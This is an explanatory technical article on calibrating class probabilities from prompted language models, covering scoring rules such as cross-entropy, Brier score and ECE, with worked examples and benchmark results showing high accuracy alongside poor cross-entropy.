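# Calibration of probability estimates from prompted language models, and why high accuracy can coexist with poor cross-entropy

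## How a prompted language model gives a probability, and what calibration means

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The text, called the prompt, can contain an instruction and the material it applies to, so the same model can sort reviews into positive and negative or assign news articles to topics without being trained for either task. Most users want a label, and some also need a probability for each label. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the labels are correct.

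Calibrated probabilities are needed when one kind of error costs more than another. Suppose a shop wants its staff to read negative reviews, and missing one costs nine times as much as reading a positive one. The staff should then read every review whose probability of being negative is above 0.1, because at 0.1 the expected cost of skipping it (0.1 × 9) equals the expected cost of reading it (0.9 × 1). This rule requires a probability rather than just a label, and it works only if one in ten of the reviews given a probability of 0.1 is actually negative. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise, that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, which cannot be calculated without class probabilities.

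### Token probability

Estienne and colleagues use the instruction "Determine if the following review is positive or negative" as an illustration. Let the review be an invented one: "The first hour drags, but the ending is superb." For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a real number, the logit, which is higher the better the token fits as a continuation. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

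P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Say that "positive" has a logit of 6.0 and "negative" one of 4.6, and that the denominator comes to 1,000. As exp(6.0) is about 403 and exp(4.6) about 99, the two words get probabilities of roughly 0.40 and 0.10. The other half of the probability lies on tokens that begin some different reply, such as the "The" of "The review is mostly favourable".

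To use the model as a classifier, the user drops that other half and rescales over the allowed labels: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. This is the token probability of "positive". When each label is a single token, the softmax denominator over the full vocabulary cancels, so the result equals a softmax over the two label logits alone. It depends only on the difference between those logits, called the log-odds. Here the difference is 1.4, the natural logarithm of odds of about four to one. Rescaling discards the total probability the model gave to the labels. If the model had given "positive" 0.004 and "negative" 0.001, the token probability would still be 0.80, although 99.5 percent of the model's probability would lie on replies that begin with neither label.

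Many labels take up more than one token. One of the topic labels in Estienne and colleagues is "Educational Institution". If the model's vocabulary splits it into two tokens, its probability is that of "Educational" after the prompt, times that of "Institution" after the prompt and "Educational": with 0.30 and 0.90, 0.27. In general, for a label a made up of M tokens,

P(a | prompt) = P(a₁ | prompt) × P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) × … × P(a_M | prompt, a₁, …, a_M₋₁)

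and the user divides this product by the sum of the corresponding products for all allowed labels. The model does not have to write anything. The user appends each candidate label to the prompt in turn and reads off how probable the model finds it. That gets round a difficulty with free text, where "The review is negative" and "Negative" express the same class but have different probabilities. It also means that the number depends on which words the user has picked as labels.

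Multiple-choice prompts are a common variant. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, list the possible answers as A and B and compute P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). Because language models tend to favour one position in a list over another, Cruz et al. ask the question with the answers in both orders and average the results.

### Stated probability and answer frequency

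The user can also ask the model for a probability directly. A prompt might end with "What is the probability that this review is positive? Answer (between 0 and 1):", and the model might write "0.95". This is a stated probability, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Cruz and colleagues word their numeric questions this way and supply the opening "0." so that the model continues with digits rather than a sentence. The model generates "95" by next-token prediction, like any other text, and no step copies the value from the logits of "positive" and "negative". The same review can therefore have a token probability of 0.80 and a stated probability of 0.95. Some prompts ask for a label first and then for the model's confidence in it. A reply of "negative, 90 percent" then means a probability of 0.10 that the review is positive, which is easy to get wrong when comparing studies.

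To obtain an answer frequency, the user runs the original prompt many times and counts how often each answer appears. If 17 of 20 replies are "positive", its answer frequency is 0.85. Replies differ because the program that runs the model normally draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing all logits before the softmax. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, the difference of 1.4 between the label logits doubles to 2.8, which raises the odds from about 4 to 1 to about 16 to 1. "Positive" then makes up about 94 percent of the labels instead of 80. Close to zero, the most probable token is drawn every time, so the count carries no information.

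When the reply is a single label and the temperature is 1, counting gives a noisy estimate of the token probability. The standard error of a share p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.8 is about 0.09 with 20 samples and 0.04 with 100. Twenty samples can yield only multiples of 0.05, and a label with a true frequency of 1 in 50 will be missing from about two thirds of such batches, giving it an estimated probability of zero. Counting measures something different when the model writes out its reasoning before the label. Each run may reason differently and reach a different conclusion, and the answer frequency reflects that variation. The token probability at the end of any one run largely misses it, because the model has already written the reasoning that leads to the label. For example, after a paragraph that closes with "so the review is favourable overall", the word "positive"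 is almost certain.

Sampled free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are counted, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for doing this and gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which should count as one answer. For classification, mapping each reply to one of the allowed labels is enough.

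### Access and cost

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read every logit, but a company's interface returns only what the company chooses. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, documents an option that returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. A task with many classes can easily have labels outside those 20, and these get no reported probability. The page also warns that support varies between models, particularly newer ones that reason before answering. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offers neither log probabilities nor a choice of temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, returned the probability of the token it had produced, but that requests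 for two or more candidates ended in a server error. In a task with two labels, this leaves the user with only one of the two probabilities needed for rescaling.

Where token probabilities are available, getting them takes one pass of the model over the prompt for single-token labels, and a little extra computation per candidate for longer labels. Stated probabilities work through any interface that returns text, but they use a few more tokens. Answer frequencies also need only text, but the user pays for every sample. The OpenAI interface will generate up to 128 replies to one request and charges for the tokens in all of them. At the price of 10 dollars per million output tokens that OpenAI set for GPT-6 Sol, a reply with 500 tokens of reasoning costs half a cent. For 10,000 reviews, that comes to 50 dollars with one reply each and 1,000 dollars with twenty, before the charge for the prompts.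 Yang and colleagues put the extra cost of some methods for estimating uncertainty at 2 to 20 times that of a normal answer, or more.

Since autumn 2026, several companies have also sold classification services that return a probability. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents an interface for "questions with bounded answers". Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, gave it a picture of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals; it returned a short record with a "probability" field of 0.0. The service charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, list similar products from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare. These products are convenient, but labelling a field "probability" does not show that its values are calibrated, so a buyer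 has to test them against outcomes like any other score.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability r, a share r turns out to be positive. Cruz and colleagues write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r

for every value r that the classifier f actually uses, where X is the input and Y is 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is not. Of the reviews given 0.80, four in five should be positive. The condition says nothing about a single review, which is either positive or not. It also holds only relative to a population. A classifier can be calibrated on film reviews and badly off on reviews of kitchen appliances, even if neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

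To check calibration one needs cases with known outcomes. Since few cases share exactly the same probability, analysts sort them into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of positives. An invented set of 1,000 reviews might give:

| Probability of "positive" | Reviews | Average probability | Share actually positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 350 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
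| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 430 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with the average probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points on the left lie above the diagonal and those on the right lie below it, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. This classifier is overconfident, because its probabilities are more extreme than the observed shares. An underconfident classifier produces a curve steeper than the diagonal. For example, it might give 0.40 to reviews of which 10% are positive and 0.60 to reviews of which 90% are positive. If the whole curve lies above or below the diagonal, the classifier is biased towards one class, and moving all the probabilities closer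 to or further from 0.5 will not remove the bias.

Some diagrams show the probability of the chosen label on the horizontal axis and the share of correct labels on the vertical axis. With two classes, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5, and overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal across the whole plot. In either version, the number of cases behind each point matters. The middle bin above holds 60 reviews, so a share of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.06, and a small departure from the diagonal there would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

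Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. Of these 1,000 reviews, 524 are positive, so a system that gave every review a 0.524 probability of being positive would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell positive reviews from negative ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration.

A language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated. A base model has learned only to predict text from a very large body of it, so its probability for "positive" is an estimate of how likely that word is to come next in such text. This is related to how often reviews of this kind are positive, but it is not the same quantity. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. This training also changes the token probabilities and can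 push them towards 0 and 1.

### Missing knowledge and uncertain outcomes

A model can give an answer a probability below 1 for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a model may give a low probability to the correct capital of Rwanda because it has learned too little, and more training data or a reference work in the prompt would resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, for which no further information supports a better forecast than 50 percent.

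Predicting a stranger's income is more like predicting a coin flip. Cruz and colleagues give models a few facts from a census record, such as age and sex, and ask whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars in the year. People with identical entries earn different amounts, so even a perfect predictor would often have to give a probability like 0.6, especially when it has few facts. A model that knows the answers to trivia questions can give probabilities near 1 throughout and be calibrated, but doing the same on the income question would make it badly overconfident. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tests made of questions with one settled answer cannot show whether a model can express uncertainty about outcomes. Reviews are somewhere in between, since most have an obvious label but two careful readers might disagree about the one that mentions a slow first hour.

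### Accuracy and F1

The usual measures of a classifier depend only on the labels it assigns. Accuracy is the share of cases that get the correct label. Precision is the share of cases labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

To compute either from probabilities, one must first convert them to labels using a threshold, usually 0.5. Husain and Saha have seen people keep that default without checking whether it suits their task. The score depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. With a threshold of 0.5, if one system gives a review a 0.51 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.99, both are counted as correct if the review is positive and wrong if it is negative. Cross-entropy depends on the probability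 given to the true class, so it differs greatly between the two systems in both cases.

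## Why equal accuracy can hide unequal cross-entropy: a worked example

### The formulas

Suppose a classifier has processed N items, and let qᵢ be the probability it gave to the true class of item i. Its cross-entropy is

CE = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. An item whose true class got a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.693, at 0.1 it adds 2.303, and every further factor of ten adds another 2.303. Many papers call this measure log loss or negative log-likelihood.

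A cross-entropy of 0.5 nats would be very good with a hundred equally common classes and mediocre with two. To make the number readable, Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, divide it by the cross-entropy of a system that ignores the input and always reports the class frequencies. If Pₖ is the share of items in class k,

normalised CE = CE / (−Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ)

With two equally common classes, the denominator is ln 2, or about 0.693. A value above 1 means that using the class frequencies as the probabilities for every item would have been better than using the system's. In that case, Ferrer and Ramos advise either recalibrating the system or replacing it with the class frequencies.

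The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability pᵢ of the positive class and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and a constant answer of 0.5 scores 0.25. With more than two classes, authors add up the squared differences over all classes, and some then divide by the number of classes. Ferrer and Ramos divide, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do not in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training a language model to forecast events. With two classes, their score would be twice Ferrer and Ramos's for the same probabilities.

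The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the M bins of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. For the invented reviews in the reliability table above, with the share of positives and the probability of "positive" in place of accuracy and confidence, this gives 0.35 × 0.16 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.43 × 0.16, or 0.141.

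AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For a random positive item with score s⁺ and a random negative one with score s⁻,

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Work on language models often applies the same formula differently, comparing the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer with that of a randomly chosen incorrect one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it this way. The two versions can give very different values for the same classifier, as the example below shows.

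### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no report scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Suppose a review has a true probability p of being positive and the classifier reports r. The expected log loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the only minimum is at r = p. The expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which also has its only minimum at r = p.

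Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute difference between r and the outcome in place of the squared difference, the expected penalty would be p + r(1 − 2p). For p = 0.7 that is 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so a forecaster would do best by reporting certainty when the chance is only 70 percent.

Ferrer and Ramos point out that accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any reported probability on the same side of the threshold as the true probability scores equally well. ECE is weak in a different way, because a system can bring it to zero by reporting the class frequencies for every item. AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores.

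### Three classifiers with the same labels

Three classifiers assign identical labels to 1,000 items, 500 in each class. Each classifier labels 900 items correctly and makes 50 errors in each class, so accuracy is 0.9. Precision and recall are both 450/500, so F1 is also 0.9. AUC is 0.9 too, because the positive item has the higher score in 81 percent of positive-negative pairs, and another 18 percent are ties, which count half.

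The classifiers differ only in the probability they give to their chosen label. One always gives it 0.9, another 0.999 and a third 0.6. The table adds a more extreme classifier, which chooses the same labels as these three, and a system that always answers 0.5.

| Probability of the chosen label | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy (nats) | Normalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.551 | 0.795 |
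| 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.469 |
| 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.692 | 0.998 |
| 0.9999 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.921 | 1.329 |
| 0.5 for both classes | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 1 |

With a probability of 0.999 on the chosen label, each of the 900 correct items adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the total loss, for a sum of 0.9. Each of the 100 errors leaves only 0.001 for the true class and adds −ln 0.001, or 6.908 nats, for a sum of 690.8, which is 99.9 percent of the total. At a confidence of 0.9, the correct items contribute 94.8 nats and the errors 230.3. Moving from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore lowers the loss on the correct items by about 94 nats and raises the loss on the errors by about 460.

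The 0.999 classifier therefore has about the same cross-entropy as the coin toss, although it labels nine in ten items correctly. Raising its confidence to 0.9999 cuts the probability left for the other class by another factor of ten, which adds 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230 nats to the average. Its cross-entropy is then a third higher than that of the coin toss, while its accuracy, F1 and AUC are still 0.9.

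### Why the Brier score gives a different order

A confidence of 0.6 has a better cross-entropy than 0.999 but a worse Brier score, 0.180 against 0.100. Both scores are strictly proper and are best at 0.9, so they differ only in how they rank miscalibrated probabilities.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that a forecast that misses the true probability p by γ has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + γ², so the direction of the miss does not matter. In the example, where p is 0.9, the score is 0.09 + 0.099² = 0.100 at a confidence of 0.999 and 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.180 at 0.6. The log score does depend on direction. Machete proves that of two equally large misses on either side of the truth, the one towards 50 percent has the lower expected log loss. Confidences of 0.801 and 0.999 are equally far from 0.9 and have the same Brier score, but their cross-entropies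 are 0.361 and 0.692. A confidence of 0.9958, which misses by only 0.0958, has the same cross-entropy as 0.6, which misses by 0.3.

Machete also finds that the spherical score, a less common proper score, favours the report that errs towards overconfidence. Properness determines which report is best, but not which of two flawed reports is worse, which depends on what people will do with the probabilities.

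Ferrer and Ramos make the dependence explicit by building both scores out of decisions. Imagine many users, each with their own threshold a, who treat an item as positive when its probability is above a. A user with threshold a pays 1/a for treating a positive item as negative and 1/(1 − a) for the opposite mistake, which are costs that make a the right threshold. If a positive item has probability q, the users with thresholds above q get it wrong. Adding up their costs over all thresholds gives

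∫ from q to 1 of (1/a) da = −ln q

which is the log loss. If one first multiplies each user's cost by a(1 − a), the sum becomes (1 − q)²/2, which is the Brier score up to a constant factor. The weight a(1 − a) is largest at a = 0.5 and shrinks to nothing near 0 and 1. The Brier score therefore gives little weight to users with very lopsided costs, and those are the people whom a false 0.999 hurts.

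The shop that wants its staff to read negative reviews can serve as a check. Let reading a positive review cost 1, and let missing a negative one cost 1, 3 or 19, which puts the right threshold for reading at 0.5, 0.25 or 0.05. For the 1,000 items the total costs are:

| Probability of the chosen label | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 3 | A miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
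| 0.9 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

With equal costs, the probabilities make no difference. When a miss costs 3, the 0.6 classifier gives a probability of 0.4 that a review it labels positive is negative, so the staff read everything and get no benefit from the labels. When a miss costs 19, the staff should read everything, but the 0.999 classifier leads them to skip 500 reviews, 50 of which are negative. Their total cost is then twice what it would have been with no classifier.

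Ferrer and Ramos recommend cross-entropy as the default, especially for high-stakes uses, because the Brier score can miss bad probabilities near 0 and 1. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) deals with rare events and accepts that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. Suppose an earthquake has a true probability of 0.001. Forecasts of 0 and 0.002 are both off by 0.001, so their expected Brier scores are equal. Under the log score, the forecast of 0.002 has an expected loss 0.0003 nats higher than a forecast of the true probability, while the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected loss.

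### When a constant confidence loses to a coin toss

The point at which the 0.999 classifier draws level with a coin toss follows from its error rate. Let a classifier make errors at rate e and always leave probability δ for the label it did not choose. Then

CE = −(1 − e) ln(1 − δ) − e ln δ

For small δ the first term is close to zero, since −ln(1 − δ) is about δ. Setting the second term equal to ln 2 gives ln δ = −(ln 2)/e, or

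δ = 2^(−1/e)

At an error rate of 0.1 this is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Because the formula leaves out the small cost of the correct items, the classifier actually falls behind slightly earlier, and the gap grows with the error rate:

| Error rate | 2^(−1/e) | Exact break-even δ | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.142 | 0.858 |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 0.00098 | 0.00099 | 0.9990 |
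| 0.05 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 | 0.999999 |

A binary classifier that is right 70 percent of the time has worse cross-entropy than a coin toss if it assigns 86 percent confidence to every prediction. At 95 percent accuracy, its confidence would have to reach about 99.9999 percent before the same thing happened. Overconfidence therefore pushes cross-entropy past the coin-toss baseline most easily on hard tasks.

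Real classifiers vary their confidence, so the rule becomes a sufficient condition for doing worse than the baseline, but not a necessary one. The errors alone contribute e times the average of −ln q over the wrongly labelled items. If the geometric mean of the true class's probabilities on those items is below 2^(−1/e), cross-entropy exceeds ln 2 regardless of the probabilities on the other items. With unequal classes, the baseline is lower and therefore harder to beat. If 10 percent of items are positive, always reporting the class frequencies yields 0.325 nats, and a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time does worse than this once δ drops below about exp(−0.325/0.05), or 0.0015, compared with one in a million for equal classes.

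### Splitting cross-entropy into two parts

In the example, nothing is wrong with the 0.999 classifier that a relabelling of its output could not cure. Anyone who reads its "0.999" as 0.9 has the 0.9 classifier. A decomposition of proper scores, which Ferrer and Ramos trace back through several decades of statistics, puts a number on this. Let q be the probability a classifier reports for its chosen label, and s the share of cases with that q in which the label is correct. For two classes, cross-entropy is the average over all items of

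[ s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ] + [ −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) ]

The left bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from s, which is zero when q = s and positive otherwise. Its average is the calibration part of the score. The average of the right bracket is the discrimination part, the cross-entropy that would remain if every q were replaced by its s. It is lower when the classifier separates the classes better. For the Brier score, the two brackets become (q − s)² and s(1 − s).

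All three classifiers have a discrimination part of 0.325 nats. The calibration part is 0 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.226 at 0.6 and 0.367 at 0.999, so miscalibration accounts for 41 percent of the cross-entropy at 0.6 and 53 percent at 0.999. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number, would remove the calibration part in both cases. The fitted number is 5.4 at 0.6 and 0.32 at 0.999.

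A classifier with the same 900 correct labels can also have a lower discrimination part of its cross-entropy. Suppose one gives 800 of its labels a probability of 0.97, and 776 of them are correct. It gives the other 200 a probability of 0.62, and 124 of them are correct. Like the 0.9 classifier, it is perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is 0.241 instead of 0.325, and its AUC is 0.956 instead of 0.9. Its confidence also helps identify its errors, since 76 of the 100 are among the 200 labels given 0.62. The AUC for telling correct from incorrect answers is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for the 0.9 classifier, which gives every answer the same confidence.

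The example confirms Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's claim that two models that are right 90 percent of the time are not interchangeable. They write that calibration separates such models, because a calibrated model flags its errors. But the 0.9 classifier is perfectly calibrated and flags none of its errors. Finding them requires discrimination between right and wrong answers, which calibration does not supply.

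On real data s is unknown, and Ferrer and Ramos suggest estimating it by fitting a recalibration function, on separate data or by cross-validation, and applying it. They call the resulting drop in the score calibration loss. Its value depends on the function chosen. In one of their simulations, with 400 items, replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its bin fitted the noise. On probabilities that were calibrated by construction, this made the score worse under cross-validation, and it indicated miscalibration that did not exist when they fitted and tested it on the same items. A function with too few parameters can miss real miscalibration. Temperature scaling did not reveal errors that came from assuming the wrong class frequencies, because it could not correct them.

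### Probabilities of zero

As q approaches 0, −ln q grows without limit, so a single item whose true class has a reported probability of 0 makes the cross-entropy of the whole test set infinite. Token probabilities rarely cause this, since the softmax gives every token more than zero. Stated probabilities can cause it because a model can write "0" or "100 percent". Answer frequencies can too, because a label missing from the sampled answers gets a frequency of 0.

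The usual remedy is to set a floor, a small ε that the evaluation program substitutes for any probability below it. Take a classifier with the same 900 correct labels that states 100 percent every time. Its correct answers add nothing to the loss and each error adds −ln ε, so its cross-entropy is 0.1 × (−ln ε), which is 0.691 with a floor of 0.001, 1.382 with a floor of one in a million and 3.454 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. The cross-entropy of the same thousand answers can therefore be slightly better than that of a coin toss or five times worse, depending on a setting that papers do not always report. Two figures are comparable only if their floors are equal. The Brier score avoids the problem because no single item can add more than 1 to its sum.

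A floor also costs the log score its properness. Ye and colleagues give a counterexample for a floor of 0.001. Let the two outcomes have true probabilities 1 − d and d, with d smaller than the floor, say 0.0005. A forecaster can report the truth, (0.9995, 0.0005), or the falsehood (1, 0). If the rare outcome occurs, both reports cost −ln 0.001, because the floor replaces both 0.0005 and 0. If the common outcome occurs, the truth costs −ln 0.9995 and the falsehood costs nothing. The expected advantage of the falsehood is

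−(1 − d) ln(1 − d)

or 0.0005 nats here. Some programs instead move the whole forecast into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before scoring it. Both reports then become (0.999, 0.001) and tie, so honesty no longer loses, but the score cannot tell the two apart.

In a comparison of finished systems, this advantage of at most about 0.001 nats per item hardly matters next to the floor's effect on outright errors. It matters more when the score is used as a training reward, because training can then push small probabilities to zero. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, for their main experiments.

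### The dispute over calibration error

Ferrer and Ramos object to the widespread practice of judging probabilities by ECE, because they think calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. The system that always reports the class frequencies shows that it is not sufficient. To show that it is not necessary, they compare image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After recalibration, ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.008 and a normalised cross-entropy of 0.101. RepVGG-a2, without recalibration, had a higher ECE of 0.032, and miscalibration made up 20 percent of its cross-entropy. But RepVGG-a2 gave better probabilities, with a normalised cross-entropy of 0.092 and lower decision costs under all three cost schemes they tried.

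Researchers who report ECE usually report accuracy too, because ECE does not measure discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos argue that these two numbers cannot rank two systems when one is better calibrated and the other is more accurate, whereas a proper score already combines calibration and discrimination. They would use a calibration measure only during development, to decide whether a system needs recalibrating, and then report the proper score.

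ECE can also fail to show how serious miscalibration is. In one test, a system judged whether two recordings had the same speaker. Recalibration reduced its normalised cross-entropy from 1.966 to 0.008, so practically all of the loss came from miscalibration. Yet the ECE was only 0.086, or 0.018 when computed from the confidence in the chosen label. The 0.086 gap is more than four times the rarer class's 2 percent share of the pairs, but it looks small because ECE measures absolute gaps. With more than two classes, the usual version of ECE also uses only the probability of the most probable class and ignores how the rest is spread.

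ECE also depends on the bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall in the same bin. The invented reviews have an ECE of 0.141 with five bins. With a single bin, the average probability is 0.537 and the share of positives is 0.524, so the ECE is 0.013. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a more extreme case. Suppose half the items are negative and get a probability of 0.499, and the other half are positive and get 0.501. Ten equal bins put a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.499. With eleven bins, both groups fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0. Even without bins, moving every probability to exactly 0.5 lowers the ECE from 0.499 to 0.

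The decomposition of cross-entropy is unstable in the same way. With predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, the cross-entropy is 0.691, all of it in the calibration term, because a recalibration could map the two values to 0 and 1. With both predictions at 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.693, all of it in the discrimination term. The split reverses while the total barely changes, which is a reason to trust the total more than the split.

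Binning has had milder effects in measurements on language models. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers at once. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the published confidences of a model called Laya with two recalibrated versions. The ECE of the published confidences ranged from 0.133 with 5 bins to 0.156 with 20, but it was the highest of the three under all five binning rules, and the ECE after temperature scaling was the lowest. The published ECE was about twice the temperature-scaled ECE under most of the rules, so the choice of bins could not reverse their order, though it could for systems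 whose ECEs are only a few percent apart.

Comparisons of calibration error are less safe between models of different accuracy. A classifier that always claims 0.999 has an ECE of 0.099 if it makes 10 percent errors and 0.019 if it makes 2 percent, though its confidence is the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.670 between accuracy and calibration error across language models and tasks, and attributes a substantial part of the apparent advantage of stronger models to this effect. The lower ECE is useful to someone who relies on the probabilities, because the more accurate model's 0.999 is closer to its actual accuracy, but it is misleading to someone who wants to know whether a model adjusts its confidence to its own errors.

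Calibration is still worth reporting because it limits how much users can lose by trusting the probabilities. Gopalan and Hu prove that users who treat calibrated probabilities as true make the best decisions possible from those probabilities alone, whatever their costs. For miscalibrated probabilities, they measure the largest loss any user could suffer by treating them as true, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. This largest loss is between the square of the ECE (in its version without bins) and twice the ECE. For the 0.999 classifier, the upper bound is 0.198. The shop for which a miss costs 19 loses 0.5 per review, or 0.026 on that scale. A low ECE therefore limits the loss for every user, including those whose costs the evaluator does not know, but it doesn't measure how much the probabilities help them.

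Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a practical reason, which is that calibration otherwise goes unmeasured. They found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one. They want benchmarks to report a calibration score next to the main result, since most already record whether each answer is correct and would only need to add the model's confidence in it.

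That proposal pairs accuracy with calibration, an approach Ferrer and Ramos reject, but the same data could be used to compute cross-entropy and estimate its calibration part. Both require only the true label and a confidence for every class. A buyer could use cross-entropy to rank systems, and the calibration part to see how much of it recalibration would remove. For the 0.999 classifier, the reported cross-entropy would be 0.692 nats, of which recalibration could remove 0.367.

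## Text classification: useful labels with probabilities worse than the class frequencies

Estienne and colleagues measured how much a prompted model's labels and probabilities can differ in quality. They computed token probabilities for every label in five datasets, using two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, AGNews contains news articles in 4 categories, and DBPedia contains encyclopaedia articles in 14. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from 20 online discussion groups. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions, each labelled with one of 77 intents such as "Card arrival" or "Pin blocked". The test sets had between 400 and 1,000 items.

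An accuracy of 60 percent is poor with 2 classes but impressive with 77. The researchers therefore divide each error rate by that of a system that always names the most common class, just as normalised cross-entropy compares probabilities with the class frequencies. On AGNews, always naming one category would give a 75 percent error rate, so Qwen's normalised error rate of 0.27 means an error rate of about 20 percent, or 80 percent accuracy. The other accuracies below are converted in the same way and treat the classes as equally common, which makes them wrong by a point or two at most.

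| Dataset | Classes | Llama: error | Llama: accuracy | Llama: cross-entropy | Qwen: error | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 95% | 0.32 |
| AGNews | 4 | 0.60 | 55% | 1.49 | 0.27 | 80% | 0.78 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 0.58 | 46% | 2.01 | 0.39 | 64% | 2.22 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.61 | 42% | 1.09 | 0.80 | 24% | 1.82 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.88 | 13% | 2.24 | 0.86 | 15% | 3.62 |

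All ten normalised error rates are below 1, but seven of the ten normalised cross-entropies are above 1. On DBPedia, Qwen labels more articles correctly than Llama but has the higher cross-entropy. Its normalised cross-entropy of 2.22 corresponds to about 5.9 nats per article, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the true category is 0.003. Reporting the class frequencies would give the true category a probability of about 0.07.

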